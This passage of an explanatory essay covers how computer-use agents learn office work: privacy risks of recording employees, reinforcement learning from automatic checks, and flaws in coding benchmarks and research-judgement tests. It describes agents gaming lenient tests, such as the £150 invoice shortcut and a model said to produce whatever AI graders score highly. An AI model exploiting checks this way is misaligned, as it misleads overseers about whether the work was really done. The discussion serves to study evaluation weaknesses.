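Making the programme optional would remove the most obvious objection, but an employee may not feel free to refuse. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* argues that the balance of power favours the employer, and Meta's employees would be deciding just after seeing thousands of colleagues lose their jobs. AgentNet's annotators were in a better position because they signed consent forms for a particular project and could review each recording before uploading it. A company could offer its staff the same review and have someone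 other than their manager keep the list of who had agreed.

An employee's consent still doesn't cover everyone in the recording. Meta couldn't use MCI on its European staff because of privacy and employment law there, according to Platformer. But The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that the software captured emails and chats between Europeans and Americans. Rights groups told Reuters that this could lead to a new dispute over European privacy rules. The Europeans couldn't pause the recording, and probably couldn't tell whether the person they were writing to had paused it.

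Maria's customer is in the same position, and might reasonably object to a data company keeping his voice. The collector doesn't need the recording, though. In ten seconds, Maria could write "customer reported two damaged doors by phone, Monday", which gives the reason for the 10 and its source without the rest of the conversation. Even a note that a call took place would show a developer that something outside the screen may have mattered. Both notes are still information about a customer and need protection, but leaking them would do much less harm than leaking the recording.

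Linking records also increases the risk from a leak. An invoice, a phone log and a set of messages each reveal fairly little on their own. Linked by customer and date, they explain Maria's decision, but they might also reveal that the customer is short of money or that Maria is looking for another job. These links make the data useful to a snooping colleague as well as to a developer. In May, Quartz reported that Meta wasn't encrypting the stored MCI data. A month later, Meta discovered that anyone on its staff could open it.

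### Work under observation

People may also work differently when they know software is recording them, as the students choosing gambles seemed to behave differently when they had to think aloud. Maria might open every delivery note before sending an invoice because she is being recorded, and a developer would mistake that for her usual routine.

Recorded employees may also have reasons to hide their best methods. Some Meta employees feared that the company would use their data to build systems that could replace them. The British laser builders had less at stake, and they still kept some details from rival laboratories. Someone who has found a quick way to do an hour's work might do it the slow way on the company laptop, and no reviewer would see anything wrong.

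Meta's privacy measures would also have changed the data. If employees follow Bosworth's advice and keep personal email off their work computers, the dataset loses little of value. The 30-minute pauses matter more, because people will use them for salary questions, complaints and disputes, the parts of office work that need the most judgement. Replacing typed words with summaries protects passwords, but a summary such as "edited an invoice" may also remove the 10 from the record of Maria's work.

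None of the reports on MCI compares how people worked before and after recording began. An employer could make this comparison without reading anyone's messages, since accounting software already logs how long an invoice stays open and how often someone corrects it later. Letting people get used to the recorder before keeping any data might also help.

Collectors should at least mark the pauses. If Maria switches off the recorder for twenty minutes and then changes 12 to 10, and the dataset joins the two halves, the change will look like the next step in continuous work. Marking the gap keeps her call private while letting the developer know that the reason for the change may be in the missing part.

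## Can learning from results supply what demonstrations omit?

Recording more of Maria's work puts her customers' and colleagues' privacy at risk, so it would help if an agent could learn her job without the extra recordings. A developer can let the agent attempt tasks, check the results with a program, and train the agent to repeat what worked. This is reinforcement learning with scores from the program instead of from a reward model trained on preference labels. The agent can find methods that nobody demonstrated, and can even learn to ask for facts it lacks. But it learns only what the program rewards, and the people who write these programs also leave things out.

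### Methods nobody demonstrated

*Qwen-CUA* reports building about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks. Each task has an instruction, a starting state that software can restore, and a program that scores the final state between 0 and 1, regardless of how the agent reached it. If an invoice should list ten doors, an agent that produces that invoice gets full marks whether it copies Maria's clicks or uses a shortcut she never learned.

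The agent makes a group of attempts at each task. Training compares each attempt's score r with the group's average r̄, and divides the difference by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ

Suppose two attempts out of ten succeed and score 1, while the other eight score 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successes get an advantage of +2 and the failures get −0.5. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, including pointless clicks, but pointless clicks also appear in failed attempts, so they gain little probability over many attempts.

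Learning from results avoids several problems with demonstrations. The agent practises in situations it has reached itself, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes without an expert standing by. It can learn how hard to push during surgery even if surgeons can't say, as long as something can measure whether the push worked. It can also become better than any available demonstrator.

Some evidence suggests that agents can already beat experts without seeing how the experts did it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark for which researchers at Berkeley took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's contribution. An agent then had five hours, with no internet access, to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The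 agents may have read some of the papers during training, and the results don't show which kind of training gave them the skill. But an agent trained to copy the published code perfectly would have produced worse code than Claude did on those 28 papers.

### Where practice gets stuck

Qwen-CUA does very well on short tasks, scoring 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, 13 points above the previous Qwen model. But on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long workflows, it fully completes only 18.5% of the tasks, although its average score with partial credit is 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completes 20.3%.

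Missing knowledge may not be the main reason for the drop. An agent that gets each of ten stages right 85% of the time will finish all ten only about 20% of the time, even if it knows everything it needs.

It's also hard to tell how much of Qwen-CUA's skill came from practice. The last round of reinforcement learning raised its score on a held-out set of tasks from 0.734 to 0.770 at best. Before that round, the model had trained on demonstrations by people and by other models. Practice probably contributed more than the last 3.6 points, because those other models may have learned from practice and the developers had learned from earlier rounds which demonstrations to collect.

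A model learns nothing from practicing a task when every attempt fails, because every score equals the average and there is no success to reinforce. The developers therefore have the model try each task eight times and keep the task only if it succeeds at least once and fails at least once. A task that the model solves once in a hundred tries has about an 8% chance of being kept.

The developers still collect human demonstrations, largely because work in specialised programs, such as engineering design tools and the 3D graphics program Blender, takes knowledge that they describe as "difficult to discover from sparse outcome feedback alone". An agent clicking around in Blender might never produce a usable model by luck, but one demonstration could get it close enough to learn the rest through practice. The developers also want demonstrations of personal workflows, because these depend on a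 user's own files, history and preferences.

### Rewarding an agent for asking

In some of the 40,000 tasks, the instruction leaves out something the agent needs to know, and a simulated user reveals it only if the agent asks. The score still depends on the final state of the computer, so asking helps only if it leads to the right result.

Maria's invoice would work well as a task of this kind. The instruction is "Correct invoice 2214 and send it to the customer", the simulated user knows that two doors arrived cracked, and the check tests whether the invoice lists ten doors. An agent that guesses will rarely type 10, while one that asks what is wrong with the invoice has a good chance of getting it right. If the agent asked only in the two attempts out of ten that succeeded, training makes asking more likely. An agent couldn't learn this from Maria's recordings, because she never asks anyone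 in them.

Simulating a user doesn't require recording a customer's voice, but the designer still has to think of the missing fact. A designer who has never worked in accounts might invent a user who knows about damaged doors but forget the £500 limit, and the agent would get no practice in asking about limits. Simulated users also answer at once, while Maria may be at lunch. If there is no penalty for asking, the agent may learn to ask her about everything. A developer could subtract a little from the score for each question, but would have to decide how to weigh Maria's time against a wrong invoice.

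Questions also reveal only what people can put into words. Even after an interviewer prompted them, the surgeons left out about a third of the steps when describing an emergency operation, and an agent asking the questions would probably do no better.

### When the brief is incomplete

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when professional tasks come with less explanation. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. Experts then compared models' work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. For one experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result.

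GPT-5 did worse on the short versions and had particular trouble working out the context. It is an old model now. The experiment also didn't give professionals the same short instructions, so we can't tell how much worse a person would have done with them. The test was fairly mild in one respect, because the data was still in the files, whereas Maria's agent could read every file on her computer without learning about the phone call.

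The main GDPval benchmark avoids most of this difficulty by supplying full context in the instructions and excluding tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real work often involves figuring out what the task is. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a well-explained task, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the person who explained it.

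Newer models still seem to have trouble with information that arrives in pieces. In experiments reported by The Decoder, Laban and colleagues gave models the same facts either in one prompt or spread over several messages. Spreading them out cut performance by 39% in earlier models and 33% in newer ones, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. An agent that learns to ask Maria the right question may therefore still make poor use of her answer. Laban suspects that real losses are larger, because the simulated users in the tests were simple and real people change their minds.

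OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one person's judgement, backed by other users' mostly negative reactions. If he's right, the model has learned what its graders measured, which didn't include everything users care about.

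### Standards missing from the tests

Suppose the check on Maria's invoice is that the total is £1,800 and the invoice has been sent. An agent could leave twelve doors on it, lower the price to £150 each, and pass. The software would then carry the £150 over to the customer's next order, which is the mistake Maria took care to avoid. A test written from her recording might not check for it. If agents found the price easier to change than the quantity, practice would make the mistake more common.

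The best evidence about such gaps comes from programming, where automatic tests are common. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report or feature request, along with the existing code, and writes a change. To count as a solution, the change must pass tests that the model can't see.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of the software projects involved to review 296 AI-written changes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

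That estimate already allows for strict or inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human changes, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a 34% approval rate would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests.

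Not all the rejections involved unwritten standards. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Collins would probably recognise those conventions as collective knowledge, like the baker's sense of how far a loaf may fall short. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code, in which case a test written this year could be out of date next year.

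METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Tests can also require things that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems they reviewed, which an earlier OpenAI model had not solved reliably.

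| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test insists on one way of solving the problem | 35.5% | The test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Test checks for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, the description covers one, and the tests cover all three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

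These come to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway because their training data included the missing information. One test needed a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had added this setting. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. A higher score on such problems may only mean that a model was trained on more information about the project.

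OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, for much the same reasons. The tasks come from projects where people had often settled the details in long discussions. The benchmark keeps the description, code and tests but leaves out the discussion. Without it, the three don't always match, just as Maria's invoice doesn't make sense without the call.

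The same audit found tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. Human reviewers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for a process that relied mainly on AI agents. The two groups also sorted other faults differently, so the difference is only weak evidence that models overlook gaps in tests.

A developer who trains on results should probably worry most about lenient tests. An impossible test is easy to detect because every attempt fails, and a filter like Qwen-CUA's removes the task. When a test lets the £150 invoice through, the agent appears to be learning a normal task. Qwen-CUA's developers check their tasks for weak tests, but a reviewer can spot a missing requirement only if they know about it.

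### Getting the standards written down

One remedy is to pay experts to write down their unwritten standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers defined what counts as an acceptable change in their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are mandatory, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a change that fails any of these scores zero.

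The second version raised the requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness. Average scores in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) were well below those on version 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
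| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores were within 8 points of each other on the old version and span about 22 points on the new one. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so stricter criteria explain only part of the drop. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints.

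At 40 hours each, writing criteria this carefully for Qwen-CUA's 40,000 training tasks would take 1.6 million hours, or about 800 people working full time for a year. A model could write criteria more cheaply, but it would need to have learned the maintainers' standards already. Expert-written criteria, like interviews, also capture only what the experts think to mention.

### Judgement without a test

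For some work, nobody can write a test that gives a result in time to be useful. It may take months to find out whether a research plan is good, so people have to judge it in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgements about AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals. Researchers in groups of four each scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. An ordinary preference label would have recorded the misreading as a preference.

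Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when counting just the judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared judgements between the two pairs of researchers, so the higher agreement wasn't just due to people giving in to the person they had talked to. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

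The best-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at general tasks. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results show no sign that better performance on checkable work brings better judgement of research plans.

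A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* reasonably objected that neither side had made much effort. The reader estimated that the researchers spent around ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might raise the models' scores, but it might also change which proposals the researchers preferred.

Models do better at judging finished work. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI had trained that grader for the task, and most faults in a finished report or spreadsheet are visible in the document itself. The experts also spent more than an hour on each comparison.

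Models' own research plans have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. This mismatch alone doesn't show that the plans were worse, since a good idea might be one that nobody else had. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the models' plans fell furthest behind on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

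In FrontierCS 2, agents often came up with better code than the original researchers had. Code can be run and timed within minutes, so an agent can discard a bad idea and try another. A research plan, by contrast, takes months of work to test. Until someone has done that work, an agent can learn only from people's judgement and whatever reasons they thought to record.
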